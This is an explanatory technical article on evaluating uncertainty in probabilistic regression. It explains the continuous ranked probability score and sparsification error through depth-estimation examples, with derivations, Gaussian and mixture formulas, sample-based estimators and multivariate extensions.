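# CRPS and sparsification error as measures of uncertainty quality in probabilistic regression

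## What makes a regression model's uncertainty good?

Regression is the prediction of a number from data, such as tomorrow's temperature, the remaining life of a bearing, or the distance from a camera to a wall. A probabilistic regression model also estimates how far off its prediction may be. Anyone relying on that estimate needs a way to check it, and two measures are widely used. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the probabilities the model assigned across the range of possible values with the value that occurred. The area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE) tests whether the predictions with the largest estimated uncertainty also have the largest errors. Good uncertainty estimates have several properties, and a model can have some without others, so it can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

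### What a model can output

Depth estimation is a useful example. A model predicts from a photograph the distance to the surface shown at each pixel. Most pixels are easy, but a pixel on the edge of an object is harder because it covers part of both the object and the background. If a chair stands 2 m from the camera and the wall behind it is at 6 m, the correct depth for a pixel on the chair's edge is either 2 m or 6 m, not a value in between.

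A regression model's simplest output is a single number. Bian, Xu and Gao (2026), in *Modeling Depth Ambiguity*, trace a well-known defect of depth models to this kind of output. When a model is trained to predict a single distance and the image doesn't make clear which surface a point belongs to, the model learns to predict a distance in between, which places the point in empty space between, for example, a chair and a wall.

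A model can predict a variance along with the number. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025) did this by training DepthAnythingV2, a large pretrained depth model, to output the mean and variance of a Gaussian for each pixel. They judged this method particularly promising among the five they tried because it gave reliable uncertainty estimates with roughly the same amount of computation as the original model. A Gaussian has only one peak, however, so at the chair's edge it can widen but can't form two peaks.

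Other methods produce several predictions and use the spread among them to estimate uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through a network repeatedly, switching off random parts of the network each time. A deep ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, each trained from different random starting weights on differently shuffled data. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, follow a common recipe. They train five networks that each output a mean and a variance, treat the outputs as an equally weighted mixture of five Gaussians, then replace the mixture with one Gaussian of the same mean and variance. This last step loses information. If three networks put the edge pixel at 2 m and two put it at 6 m, the single Gaussian peaks at 3.6 m, where there is no surface.

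A designer can also turn regression into classification by dividing the range of distances into bins and having the network output a probability for each one. AdaBins, a depth model that Landgraf and colleagues cite, takes this approach. High probabilities in two separate bins can represent two surfaces, each located to within the width of a bin.

A mixture distribution can have several peaks without dividing the depth range into bins. The networks of Bian and colleagues output four candidate distances per pixel, each with its own scale and weight (the weights sum to one). When an application needs a single depth, the method picks the candidate with the highest probability density instead of averaging. On one test set, this reduced the error at object boundaries from 57 to 25 mm. Adding outputs but keeping the single-peak training reduced the error only to 50 mm, so most of the gain came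 from representing both surfaces at a boundary.

### From a distribution to two numbers

All of these outputs describe a predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities a model assigns to all possible values of the outcome for one input. Even a single number describes one, with all the probability on that value. The most convenient way to write a predictive distribution is as its cumulative distribution function, F, where F(y) is the probability that the outcome is at most y. F rises from 0 to 1 as y increases. For a set of samples, it rises in equal steps, one at each sample. For bins, it is the running total of the bin probabilities.

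A mixture for the edge pixel might put weight 0.6 on the chair and 0.4 on the wall, with each peak a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Its CDF, F, rises steeply to 0.6 around 2 m, stays flat across the empty air, and rises to 1 around 6 m.

Most users want a simpler summary than the full curve. A point prediction is the single value reported from the distribution. For this pixel, it could be the mean (3.6 m), the median (about 2.1 m) or the highest peak (2.0 m), so the choice matters. A scalar uncertainty is one number per case that measures how uncertain the prediction is. One example is the standard deviation, the usual measure of a distribution's spread, which is 1.96 m here.

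*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that both choices can be derived from a loss, the penalty for a wrong answer. The best answer is the one with the lowest expected loss under the distribution, and that lowest expected loss is the uncertainty. Squared error gives the mean as the point prediction and the variance as the uncertainty. A logarithmic penalty on the whole distribution gives entropy, which measures how thinly the probability is spread, regardless of how far apart the likely values are. If the wall moves from 6 m back to 20 m, the standard deviation rises from 1.96 to 8.8 m, but the entropy doesn't change. Two people who choose different losses can therefore disagree about which pixels are uncertain, even if they start from the same distribution.

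### Accuracy, calibration, sharpness and ranking

Accuracy depends only on the point prediction. If a model predicts 2.1 m for a surface at 2.0 m, the error is 0.1 m regardless of the predicted uncertainty.

A regression model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often outcomes actually occur. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bearing with a predicted life of 120 ± 15 weeks, expressed as a 95% interval. If the model is calibrated, about 95 of every 100 such bearings fail inside their intervals. If only 70 do, the model is overconfident. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibration" more loosely to mean accurate predictions and correct uncertainty taken together, so the term's meaning depends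 on the paper.

Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distribution is, regardless of the outcome. An interval of ±15 weeks is sharper than one of ±50 weeks. Sharpness matters because a model can achieve high coverage just by making its intervals wide. If it predicts between zero and a thousand weeks for every bearing, its intervals will almost always contain the outcome.

Ranking means that stated uncertainty is larger where errors are larger. A depth model ranks well if its uncertainty is high along the edge of a chair, where its errors are largest, and low on a flat wall. *Bayesian Kolmogorov–Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures* (Eidi, Jigjid and colleagues, 2026) calls this informativeness and measures it separately from calibration and sharpness.

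A model can have any one of the four properties without the others. Suppose half the pixels in a test set are easy and half are hard. The true distances scatter around the best possible prediction by about 0.1 m for the easy pixels and 1 m for the hard ones.

| Output | Its one merit | Its faults |
|---|---|---|
| The best possible point prediction, with a stated spread of 10 m on easy pixels and 5 m on hard ones | Accuracy | Spread far too wide, and widest where errors are smallest |
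| The distribution of all distances in the data, identical for every pixel | Calibration | Poor point predictions, wide spread, no order among pixels |
| 5 m with a spread of 0.01 m for every pixel | Sharpness | Outcomes almost always miss the stated range; no order among pixels |
| A prediction 4 m off on easy pixels and 8 m off on hard ones, with stated spreads of 40 and 80 m | Ranking | Large errors, and spreads ten times too wide |

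A weather forecaster can produce calibrated but useless output by issuing the climate average every day. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) simulated this case. Each day's outcome came from a Gaussian with variance 1 around a centre that changed from day to day. An ideal forecaster knew the centre, while a climatological forecaster ignored it and issued the same Gaussian, with variance 2, every day. If a forecaster is calibrated, the values of F at the outcomes should be uniform between 0 and 1. Over 10,000 days, both forecasters passed this test, as did two others with deliberate flaws. The paper recommends looking for the sharpest distributions among the calibrated ones.

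Trained networks can also be similarly accurate but differ in calibration. Eidi and colleagues predicted turbulent stresses in fluids with two kinds of network whose typical errors were almost equal, near 0.046. The gap between the stated and actual coverage of their intervals averaged about 0.06 for one kind and 0.13 for the other. On a flow geometry absent from training, the better calibrated model's error rose to 0.116, its intervals became too narrow, and its uncertainty estimates ranked the errors less accurately.

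### Noise and lack of knowledge

Researchers usually divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data, such as the jitter of a distance sensor, and collecting more readings does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, for instance when a model trained on living rooms receives a picture of a cave. Noise can be constant (homoscedastic) or vary with the input (heteroscedastic). It varies in depth estimation, where Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues expect more uncertainty on featureless surfaces than on richly textured ones. If the noise is the same everywhere, even the true distribution has the same spread for every case, so spread cannot be used to rank the cases.

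For models that produce several predictions, the standard approach splits the total variance into an epistemic part, which is the variance of the predicted means, and an aleatoric part, which is the average of the predicted noise variances. For the ensemble with three votes for the chair and two for the wall, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the epistemic part is 3.84 m² and the aleatoric part is 0.01 m². If a single network outputs the same two-peaked mixture, all 3.85 m² counts as aleatoric because there is only one prediction, so the split depends on how the model produced the distribution.

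The definition of epistemic uncertainty is also disputed. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues against the common view that it is the part more data would remove. In Young's counterexample, someone tosses a coin once and hides it, and the model must predict a label that equals the hidden coin. All training data come from a region where the labels are fresh, unrelated coin flips. The uncertainty is pure ignorance, yet no amount of further training data reduces it, while one observation from where the label equals the hidden coin removes it. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes a related conflict. If only two models remain possible and each predicts a different answer with certainty, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when defined as disagreement, and close to zero when defined by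 the number of models left.

Both the CRPS and the AUSE can be computed without settling this. The CRPS uses the final distribution and the AUSE uses whatever scalar uncertainty the user supplies, so neither can show whether a model has divided its uncertainty correctly between the two sources.

### One outcome for each input

Checking any of this is difficult mainly because the true distribution is never available. The test set holds a single measured distance for the edge pixel, say 6.0 m. If the model gave the wall a probability of 0.4, we can't tell from one measurement whether the right probability was 0.4 or, for example, 0.9.

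*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) turned this into an impossibility proof for forecasters that always give the same distribution for the same input, in settings where no exact input occurs twice. For any test that such a forecaster has some chance of passing, there is another possible world in which the forecaster is badly wrong on practically every input and passes at least as often. The intuition is that a world where each pixel's distance is random and a world where each distance was fixed in advance can produce identical data sets if nobody measures the same pixel twice.

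Evaluation therefore has to pool many cases, and errors in different groups can cancel out in the pooled result. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model can look calibrated overall even if every outcome for men falls below its predicted median and every outcome for women falls above it. Stricter checks test calibration within smaller sets of cases. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes calibration at each level of stated uncertainty from calibration for each kind of input. A model can be calibrated on average without being calibrated in either of these senses.

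Another way to pool cases is to average a score over them. The most common alternative to the CRPS is the log score, also called negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the density that the model gave to the outcome, averaged over cases. Lower values are better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) lists it as strictly proper, which means that its expected value is best only when the predicted distribution is the true one. A single outcome does not reveal the true distribution, but over many outcomes a model cannot improve its average score by predicting a different one. For an outcome of 6.0 m, the two-peaked mixture scores about −0.5, and a single wide Gaussian with the same mean and variance scores 2.3. A narrow Gaussian at 3.6 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m scores about 287, so one confident mistake can dominate the average of a whole test set.

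The CRPS also scores the distribution, but it uses the squared gap between F and a step function at the outcome instead of the density at one point. Accuracy and a well-scaled spread both improve it. The AUSE takes only an error and a scalar uncertainty for each case, and uses the uncertainty only to rank the cases. Multiplying every stated standard deviation by ten makes a calibrated model severely underconfident but does not change the AUSE computed from those standard deviations.

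## How is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) calculated?

The CRPS dates from the 1970s, when decision analysts wanted a way to pay people for stating their probabilities honestly. In *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, Matheson and Winkler (1973) criticized scores such as the log score for ignoring how much probability lies close to the outcome. If a surface is at 6.0 m, a model that puts all its probability between 5.5 and 5.9 m gets the same infinitely bad log score as one that puts it all between 1 and 2 m.

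Matheson and Winkler scored the cumulative distribution function instead, and published their work as *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions* (1976). They mention in a footnote that Brown had reached an apparently equivalent rule by a different route, and Nane and Cooke (2023), in *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores*, credit the definition to a 1974 publication by Brown. For a long time few people used the score, partly because the integral was awkward to evaluate. Meteorologists took a new interest in it around 2000, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out its theory and gave formulas that made it practical. Most people cite the 2007 version in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*.

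Write x for any possible value, y for the value that occurred, and 1{x ≥ y} for the step function that is 0 below y and 1 from y upwards. This step is the F of a forecaster who knew the outcome in advance. The CRPS is the squared gap between the two curves, integrated over all values:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Lower is better, and only a distribution with all its probability on the outcome scores zero.

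For the pixel on the edge of the chair, suppose for simplicity that the model puts probability 0.6 at exactly 2 m and 0.4 at exactly 6 m. F is then 0 up to 2 m, 0.6 from 2 to 6 m, and 1 beyond that. If the true surface is the wall at 6 m, the step stays at 0 until 6 m. The gap is 0.6 over 4 m, so the score is 0.6² × 4 = 1.44 m. If the true surface is the chair, the gap is 0.4 over the same 4 m, which gives 0.4² × 4 = 0.64 m.

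The CRPS can be calculated without a probability density, so it also works for distributions that don't have one. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of rainfall forecasts, which assign a positive probability to exactly zero rainfall.

### Thresholds, quantiles and distances

The same number comes out of three other calculations, and each suits a different kind of model output.

Matheson and Winkler started from yes-or-no questions, such as whether the surface is within a threshold distance of 4 m. The Brier score for such a question is the squared difference between the stated probability of yes and the answer, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The edge-pixel model gives a probability of 0.6, so if the surface is at 6 m, the Brier score is 0.36. Someone who doesn't know which threshold the experimenter will pick does best by stating honest probabilities at all of them. But the score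 would still depend on an arbitrary threshold, so Matheson and Winkler integrated it over every threshold, which gives the CRPS. For the edge pixel, the Brier score is 0.36 at every threshold between 2 and 6 m and zero elsewhere, so the CRPS is again 1.44 m.

They also let the experimenter weight some thresholds more heavily than others. Putting equal weights on a finite list of ordered values gives the ranked probability score, which meteorologists were already using for ordered categories. The CRPS is the continuous version of that score.

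The quantile calculation works along the probability axis instead. The quantile at level τ, written F⁻¹(τ), is the value that the outcome should stay below with probability τ. The quantile loss (or pinball loss) charges τ for every metre by which the outcome lies above this quantile, and 1 − τ for every metre by which it lies below. The CRPS is twice the quantile loss, integrated over all levels from 0 to 1:

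CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ QL(τ) dτ, where QL(τ) is the quantile loss at level τ

The proof starts with the values of x below the outcome, where the squared gap is F(x)², which equals the integral of 2τ from 0 to F(x). Changing the order of integration shows that each level τ contributes 2τ times the distance from its quantile up to the outcome, which is twice its quantile loss. The same argument with 1 − τ covers the values above the outcome. In the example, every level up to 0.6 has its quantile at 2 m, so its quantile loss is 4τ if the surface is at 6 m, while higher levels have zero loss. The CRPS is therefore twice the integral of 4τ from 0 to 0.6, which is 1.44 m.

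Matheson and Winkler also built scores from the quantile loss, using the "newsboy problem" of how many papers to order when running out costs a different amount from having papers left over. They described these scores as a completely different family from the threshold-based ones. With equal weight on all quantile levels, however, the quantile loss also gives the CRPS.

Finally, the score can be written in terms of distances between random draws:

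CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the predictive distribution, and E is the average over draws. The formula holds whenever the distribution has a finite mean. Each average distance in it equals the integral, over all x, of the probability that x lies between the two points. A value x below the outcome y lies between X and y with probability F(x), and a value above y does so with probability 1 − F(x). Any x lies between X and X′ with probability 2F(x)(1 − F(x)). Subtracting half of this from F(x) leaves F(x)², and subtracting half of it from 1 − F(x) leaves (1 − F(x))², which are the squared gaps in the original definition.

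If the outcome for the edge pixel is the wall, the average distance from a draw to the wall is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 m. Two draws land on different surfaces with probability 0.48, so the average distance between them is 0.48 × 4 = 1.92 m. The CRPS is the first distance minus half the second, or 2.4 − 0.96 = 1.44 m. *The Continuous Ranked Probability Score for Circular Variables* (Grimit, Gneiting and colleagues, 2006) describes the subtracted term as a correction for sharpness that makes the score proper.

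### Point predictions and units

If a model outputs a single number m, F is also a step function, with its step at m. The gap between the two step functions is 1 between m and y and 0 elsewhere, so the CRPS is the absolute error, |m − y|. Gneiting and Raftery emphasise that this allows models that output a single number to be compared directly with models that output a distribution. For example, a depth model that always outputs one distance can appear in the same table as a mixture model, with its mean absolute error in the CRPS column.

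The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome, because F has no unit and dx has the unit of the outcome. A CRPS of 0.2 m is therefore 20 cm, and an average over many cases scales in the same way. A forecaster who predicts a uniform distribution between 0 and H expects a score of H/6, which grows by a factor of 100 with a change from metres to centimetres. Nane and Cooke mistakenly give this expected score as H²/6, which grows by a factor of 10,000, because they leave out the density 1/H of the outcome.

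CRPS has the same unit as the outcome, so a raw average of CRPS values over bearing lifetimes in weeks and wall distances in metres would be meaningless. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (*TABRELIBENCH*, 2026) compared models on 81 regression data sets from many fields. They ranked the models within each data set and then averaged the ranks. To analyse the scores themselves, they divided each CRPS by the standard deviation of the outcomes in the training data.

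### The Gaussian formula

For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has an exact solution. Let z = (y − μ)/σ, which is the error measured in standard deviations, and let φ and Φ be the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Then:

CRPS = σ × ( z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π )

The distance form explains the pieces. The average distance from a draw to the outcome is σ times the first two terms. The difference between two draws is a Gaussian with variance 2σ², whose average absolute value is 2σ/√π, and half of that is the last term. For a standard Gaussian prediction, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, the formula gives:

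| Outcome y | z(2Φ(z) − 1) | 2φ(z) | 1/√π | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7979 | 0.5642 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.6827 | 0.4839 | 0.5642 | 0.602 |
| 2 | 1.9090 | 0.1080 | 0.5642 | 1.453 |

For any other Gaussian, the CRPS is the standard normal score at the same standardized error, multiplied by σ. If a depth model predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 m and its mean is off by 0.2 m, its CRPS is 0.145 m. Even when the mean equals the outcome, the CRPS is 0.234σ, because some of the probability still lies away from the outcome.

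For large errors the CRPS approaches |y − μ| − 0.564σ, so it grows linearly with the error. The narrow Gaussian at 3.6 m had a log score of about 287 for an outcome of 6.0 m. Its CRPS for the same outcome is 2.34 m, slightly less than its absolute error of 2.4 m.

The signs in the formula differ between papers, so they should be checked before the formula is copied. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, where higher is better, so they put a minus sign in front of the integral and give the Gaussian formula as σ × ( 1/√π − 2φ(z) − z(2Φ(z) − 1) ). Grimit and colleagues use the form given here. Wibbeke and colleagues define the CRPS so that smaller is better, but the Gaussian formula in the preprint of their paper has the reversed signs, so a program that minimised it would push predictions away from the outcomes. A quick test is to set y = μ and σ = 1, which should give +0.234.

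Exact formulas exist for many other distributions, including the gamma, beta, log-normal and generalised extreme value distributions, which Zamo and Naveau (2017) list in *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information*. Nane and Cooke give a particularly simple formula for the uniform distribution from L to H. If the outcome y falls outside this range, the CRPS is the distance from y to the nearer end plus (H − L)/3. Inside the range, it is ((y − L)³ + (H − y)³) / (3(H − L)²), which is lowest at the centre, where it equals (H − L)/12.

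### Mixtures and bins

Gaussian mixtures also have an exact formula. Let A(d, s²) be the average absolute value of a Gaussian with mean d and variance s²:

A(d, s²) = d(2Φ(d/s) − 1) + 2sφ(d/s)

If component i has weight wᵢ, mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², Grimit and colleagues give the score as:

CRPS = Σᵢ wᵢ A(y − μᵢ, σᵢ²) − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ A(μᵢ − μⱼ, σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

The single sum is the average distance between a draw and the outcome, and the double sum, over every pair of components, is the average distance between two draws. For a mixture of four candidate depths, the single sum has four terms and the double sum has sixteen.

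In the edge pixel's mixture, both peaks have a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If the outcome is the wall, the single sum is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0.080 = 2.432 m. The double sum, including its factor of 1/2, is 0.989 m, and subtracting it gives a CRPS of 1.443 m. The simplified version, with zero-width peaks, gave 1.44 m, so the width of the peaks hardly matters here.

Scoring each component separately and averaging the results by weight is a common mistake. For the edge pixel, it gives 2.38 m instead of 1.443 m because the average ignores the distances between draws from different components. The same mistake is possible with a deep ensemble whose members each output a Gaussian. The mixture formula scores such an ensemble exactly, without merging its Gaussians into one.

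If a model divides the range into bins and spreads the probability evenly within each bin, F is piecewise linear. Suppose F rises from a to b across a bin of width w. If the bin lies below the outcome, it adds w(a² + ab + b²)/3 to the CRPS. If it lies above, 1 − a and 1 − b replace a and b in this expression. The bin that contains the outcome must be split at the outcome, where the value of F is found by linear interpolation.

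### Samples and the bias of small samples

Many models supply only samples. Given M draws x₁ to x_M, the usual approach is to put probability 1/M on each one and apply the distance form:

Plain estimator = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Suppose three networks in a five-network ensemble predict that a surface is 2 m away, and the other two predict 6 m. If the true distance is 6 m, the average absolute error is 2.4 m. The average absolute difference between predictions, over all 25 ordered pairs, is 1.92 m. Subtracting half of this from the average error gives a plain CRPS estimate of 1.44 m.

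This is the exact CRPS of a distribution that consists of those five values. If they are random draws from some larger distribution, however, the plain estimator is too high on average as an estimate of that distribution's score. Of the M² pairs in the double sum, M pair a draw with itself and contribute a distance of zero. The average distance between draws therefore comes out too small by a factor of (M − 1)/M, and the formula subtracts too little. The expected excess is:

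E|X − X′| / (2M)

For a standard Gaussian, E|X − X′| is 2/√π, or 1.128, so with ten draws the plain estimator exceeds the true CRPS by 0.056 on average. If the outcomes also come from a standard Gaussian, the true average CRPS is 0.564, and the estimate is 10% too high. With M draws, the relative error is 1/M for any predictive distribution that matches the truth, because the true average score is then half of E|X − X′|. The error is 20% with five draws and 1% with a hundred, regardless of the number of test cases.

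The remedy is to average over pairs of different draws only, by dividing the double sum by M(M − 1) instead of M²:

Fair estimator = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The name "fair" comes from the statistician Ferro. For the five networks, the fair estimator raises the subtracted term from 0.96 to 1.2 m, which lowers the estimate from 1.44 to 1.2 m. The fair estimator is unbiased when the draws are independent, but it makes sense only as part of an average over many cases. With only two draws, for example, its value for a single case is zero whenever the outcome falls between them, however far apart they are.

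Zamo and Naveau showed that four estimators in the literature reduce to these two, and simulated both with standard Gaussian draws. Neither was precise for a single outcome. Errors of 10% still occurred with several hundred draws, and going from 100 to 300 draws narrowed the middle half of the errors only from about ±7% to about ±4%. Averages over many cases were much better. The average fair score was close to the true value even with small samples, whereas the average plain score settled at a value that was too high.

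Which estimator to use depends on what the model's user receives. Zamo and Naveau recommend the plain estimator for judging an ensemble as it stands, since a user who receives ten values has only those ten to work with. They recommend the fair one for estimating how well the underlying distribution would do with unlimited draws. The choice matters most when one model has an exact formula and another supplies ten samples, because the plain estimator would make the sampled model's CRPS about 10% worse even if both models had the same distribution.

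The bias also affects training. Kelen, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Free Data Uncertainty for Neural Network Regression*, feed random noise into a network so that each run gives a different draw, then train it to minimise a CRPS computed from those draws. The plain estimator subtracts too little for spread, so using it as the loss favours distributions that are too narrow, contrary to the paper's warning that it would make the network underconfident. If the true distribution is a standard Gaussian and the loss uses ten draws, the best Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 0.83 under the plain estimator and 1 under the fair estimator.

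Computing all the pairs is slow for large samples, since 1,000 draws make a million pairs. Sorting avoids this. Once the draws are in increasing order, the i-th one is the larger member of i − 1 pairs and the smaller member of M − i pairs. It therefore enters the total distance with a net weight of 2i − M − 1, and the double sum becomes a single one:

Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| = 2 Σᵢ (2i − M − 1) x₍ᵢ₎, where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest draw

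For the draws 2, 2, 2, 6 and 6, the weights are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The weighted sum is 24 m and the total distance is twice that, 48 m, which matches the pairwise calculation. Sorting M draws takes a number of steps proportional to M log M, roughly 10,000 for 1,000 draws, and either estimator can use the sorted list. Zamo and Naveau studied an estimator that needs only a sorted list and proved that it equals the unbiased one. Eight years later, Kelen and colleagues believed they were the first to describe a fast version of the unbiased estimator.

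### Quantile grids

Some models output a set of quantiles, such as those at the 5%, 15%, 25%, ..., 95% levels. The CRPS can then be estimated from its quantile form by averaging the quantile loss over these levels and doubling the result. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, note that this estimate converges to the CRPS as an evenly spaced grid of levels becomes finer.

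The placement of the quantile levels matters when there are only a few. Zamo and Naveau compared a grid at 1/M, 2/M and so on, with its last level just below 1, against a grid at the midpoints (i − 0.5)/M. They treated the quantiles as samples and applied both estimators. The plain estimator on the midpoint grid was far more accurate than any other combination, even with fewer than ten quantiles. On this grid, the plain estimator equals twice the average quantile loss.

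The fair estimator is the wrong choice for quantiles because it corrects for the randomness of independent draws, and quantiles aren't random. With ten midpoint quantiles of a standard Gaussian and an outcome of 0, the plain estimator gives 0.239, close to the true value of 0.234. The fair estimator gives 0.180, which is 23% too low.

Calculating the CRPS from sparse or uneven quantiles requires an extra assumption about the shape of F between them. Nane and Cooke worked with 6,761 predictions by human experts who had stated only their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. To calculate a CRPS, they first had to fill in F between those points, and the scores depend partly on how they did so.

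### Outcomes with more than one number

The CRPS scores one number at a time. For a vector, such as the depths of all the pixels in an image or the output of several power plants, people usually compute it for each component and average the results. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that people who forecast several time series at once most often do this with the quantile version.

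The average does not measure whether the model predicts the correlations between pixels correctly. For example, two neighbouring pixels on the chair's edge might each be equally likely to show the chair at 2 m or the wall at 6 m, but always show the same surface as each other. One model predicts these joint outcomes correctly. Another gives each pixel the right probabilities but treats the pixels as independent, so it puts half its probability on combinations that never occur. Both models have a CRPS of 1 m at each pixel, whatever the outcome.

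Errors like this can be costly. Marcotte and colleagues describe a manager who has to decide a day ahead which solar plants to run and how much electricity to sell, and who pays a fine for any shortfall. If the forecast misses the correlation between neighbouring plants, the manager may run plants in only one area, where a single bank of clouds could cut most of the output.

Gneiting and Raftery introduced the energy score to cover whole vectors. It keeps the distance form of the CRPS but measures straight-line distance between vectors:

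Energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

In one dimension, the energy score is the CRPS. The general version raises the distances to a power between 0 and 2, and Ziel and Berk describe a power of 1 as the standard choice. For the two pixels, the model with the correct correlation has an energy score of 1.41 m and the independent model has 1.71 m, whichever surface is the true one. The score can be computed from samples alone, where each sample is a whole vector.

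Researchers disagree about how well the energy score detects wrong correlations in practice. Pinson and Tastu concluded from an influential 2013 simulation with pairs of Gaussian variables that it barely detects them. Ziel and Berk re-examined that study, added new simulations, and found that the energy score did comparatively well. Marcotte and colleagues then tested five common scores, including the energy score and the average CRPS, on 19 kinds of forecasting error. With realistic numbers of variables and test cases, none of the scores detected some basic errors. Even with a strictly proper score, the difference in score between the true distribution and a wrong one can be too small to show up in a limited test set.

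The distance form also extends to outcomes that don't lie on a line, such as wind directions. Directions of 350° and 10° are only 20° apart, but the ordinary CRPS would use a difference of 340°. Grimit and colleagues replaced the absolute differences with angles around the circle, which gives a proper score for directions. A single predicted direction scores its angular error, and a forecast that gives all directions equal probability scores 45° regardless of the actual direction.

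## How does the CRPS weigh accuracy against spread?

A model can lower its CRPS by predicting closer to the outcome or by giving a spread that better matches its errors. An identity for the expected score shows how much each affects the score and proves that the CRPS is strictly proper.

### Why the true distribution scores best

Let G be the cumulative distribution function of the true distribution for one input, and F the model's. At any value x, the step function in the CRPS equals 1 if the outcome is at most x, which happens with probability G(x), and 0 otherwise. The expected squared gap at x is therefore:

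G(1 − F)² + (1 − G)F² = G(1 − G) + (F − G)²

Integrating over all values of x gives the expected score:

Expected CRPS = ∫ G(1 − G) dx + ∫ (F − G)² dx

Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, derives the same identity by a longer route, using integration by parts.

The first integral doesn't contain F, so no model can reduce it. The second measures the model's own errors. It is never negative, and it is zero only if F equals G everywhere, because two cumulative distribution functions that differ at one point also differ over a short interval beside it. The true distribution therefore has a lower expected score than any other, which makes the CRPS strictly proper. This argument assumes that the distributions have finite means, so that the integrals are finite.

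In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) call the two parts the Bayes risk, which they relate to noise in the data, and the excess risk, which they relate to lack of knowledge. The Bayes risk depends on the model's input. A depth model given two photographs of a chair from different angles has a lower Bayes risk, on average, than one given a single photograph.

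For the pixel on the chair's edge, the model gave the wall at 6 m a probability of 0.4 and the chair at 2 m a probability of 0.6. If those probabilities are right, the expected CRPS is 0.6 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.96 m, which is equal to the floor. If the right probability for the wall is 0.9, the floor is 0.1 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.36 m, but the model's error adds 0.5² × 4 = 1 m, for a total of 1.36 m.

Both terms contain G, which is unknown for real data, so the mean CRPS estimates only their sum. A high value can come from a bad model or from noisy data. Comparing two models on the same cases with the same inputs avoids this problem because the floor is the same for both. The difference between their expected scores comes entirely from their errors.

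### Errors in the centre and in the spread

Suppose that outcomes come from a standard Gaussian, and that the model predicts a Gaussian with the right centre and a standard deviation of s. The difference between a draw from the prediction and the outcome is a Gaussian with variance 1 + s², so the distance form of the CRPS gives:

Expected CRPS = √(2/π) × √(1 + s²) − s/√π

If the centre is wrong by m, the first term becomes A(m, 1 + s²), where A is the function from the mixture formula. Bolin and Wallin (2019) prove the general version in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*. The table gives some values, with the expected log score for comparison.

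| Error in the centre | Stated spread s | Expected CRPS | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.564 | 1.419 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.610 | 2.226 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.656 | 1.737 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.835 | 1.919 |
| 1 | √2 | 0.808 | 1.766 |

The true distribution has the lowest expected score, 0.564. Halving the spread adds 0.046, doubling it adds 0.092, and moving the centre by one standard deviation adds 0.271. Halving the spread therefore increases the score as much as moving the centre by 0.40 standard deviations, and doubling it as much as moving the centre by 0.57.

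A wider spread can partly make up for an error in the centre. When the centre is wrong by 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the root-mean-square error is √2. Raising the stated spread from 1 to √2 lowers the expected CRPS from 0.835 to 0.808. The CRPS therefore rewards a spread close to the size of the errors the model actually makes, but the improvement here offsets only about a tenth of the increase in expected CRPS caused by the wrong centre.

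Accuracy also limits how much a good spread can improve the CRPS. A model that predicts the correct centre with no spread has an expected CRPS of 0.798, which is its mean absolute error. Adding the correct Gaussian spread lowers this by 29%, to 0.564. A model with no spread but 30% smaller errors would therefore score better than this perfectly calibrated one. A spread more than 2.83 times too wide scores worse than no spread.

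The log score is worse for the model with the right centre and half the right spread (2.226) than for the model whose centre is wrong by a full standard deviation (1.919), whereas the CRPS is much better for the first model.

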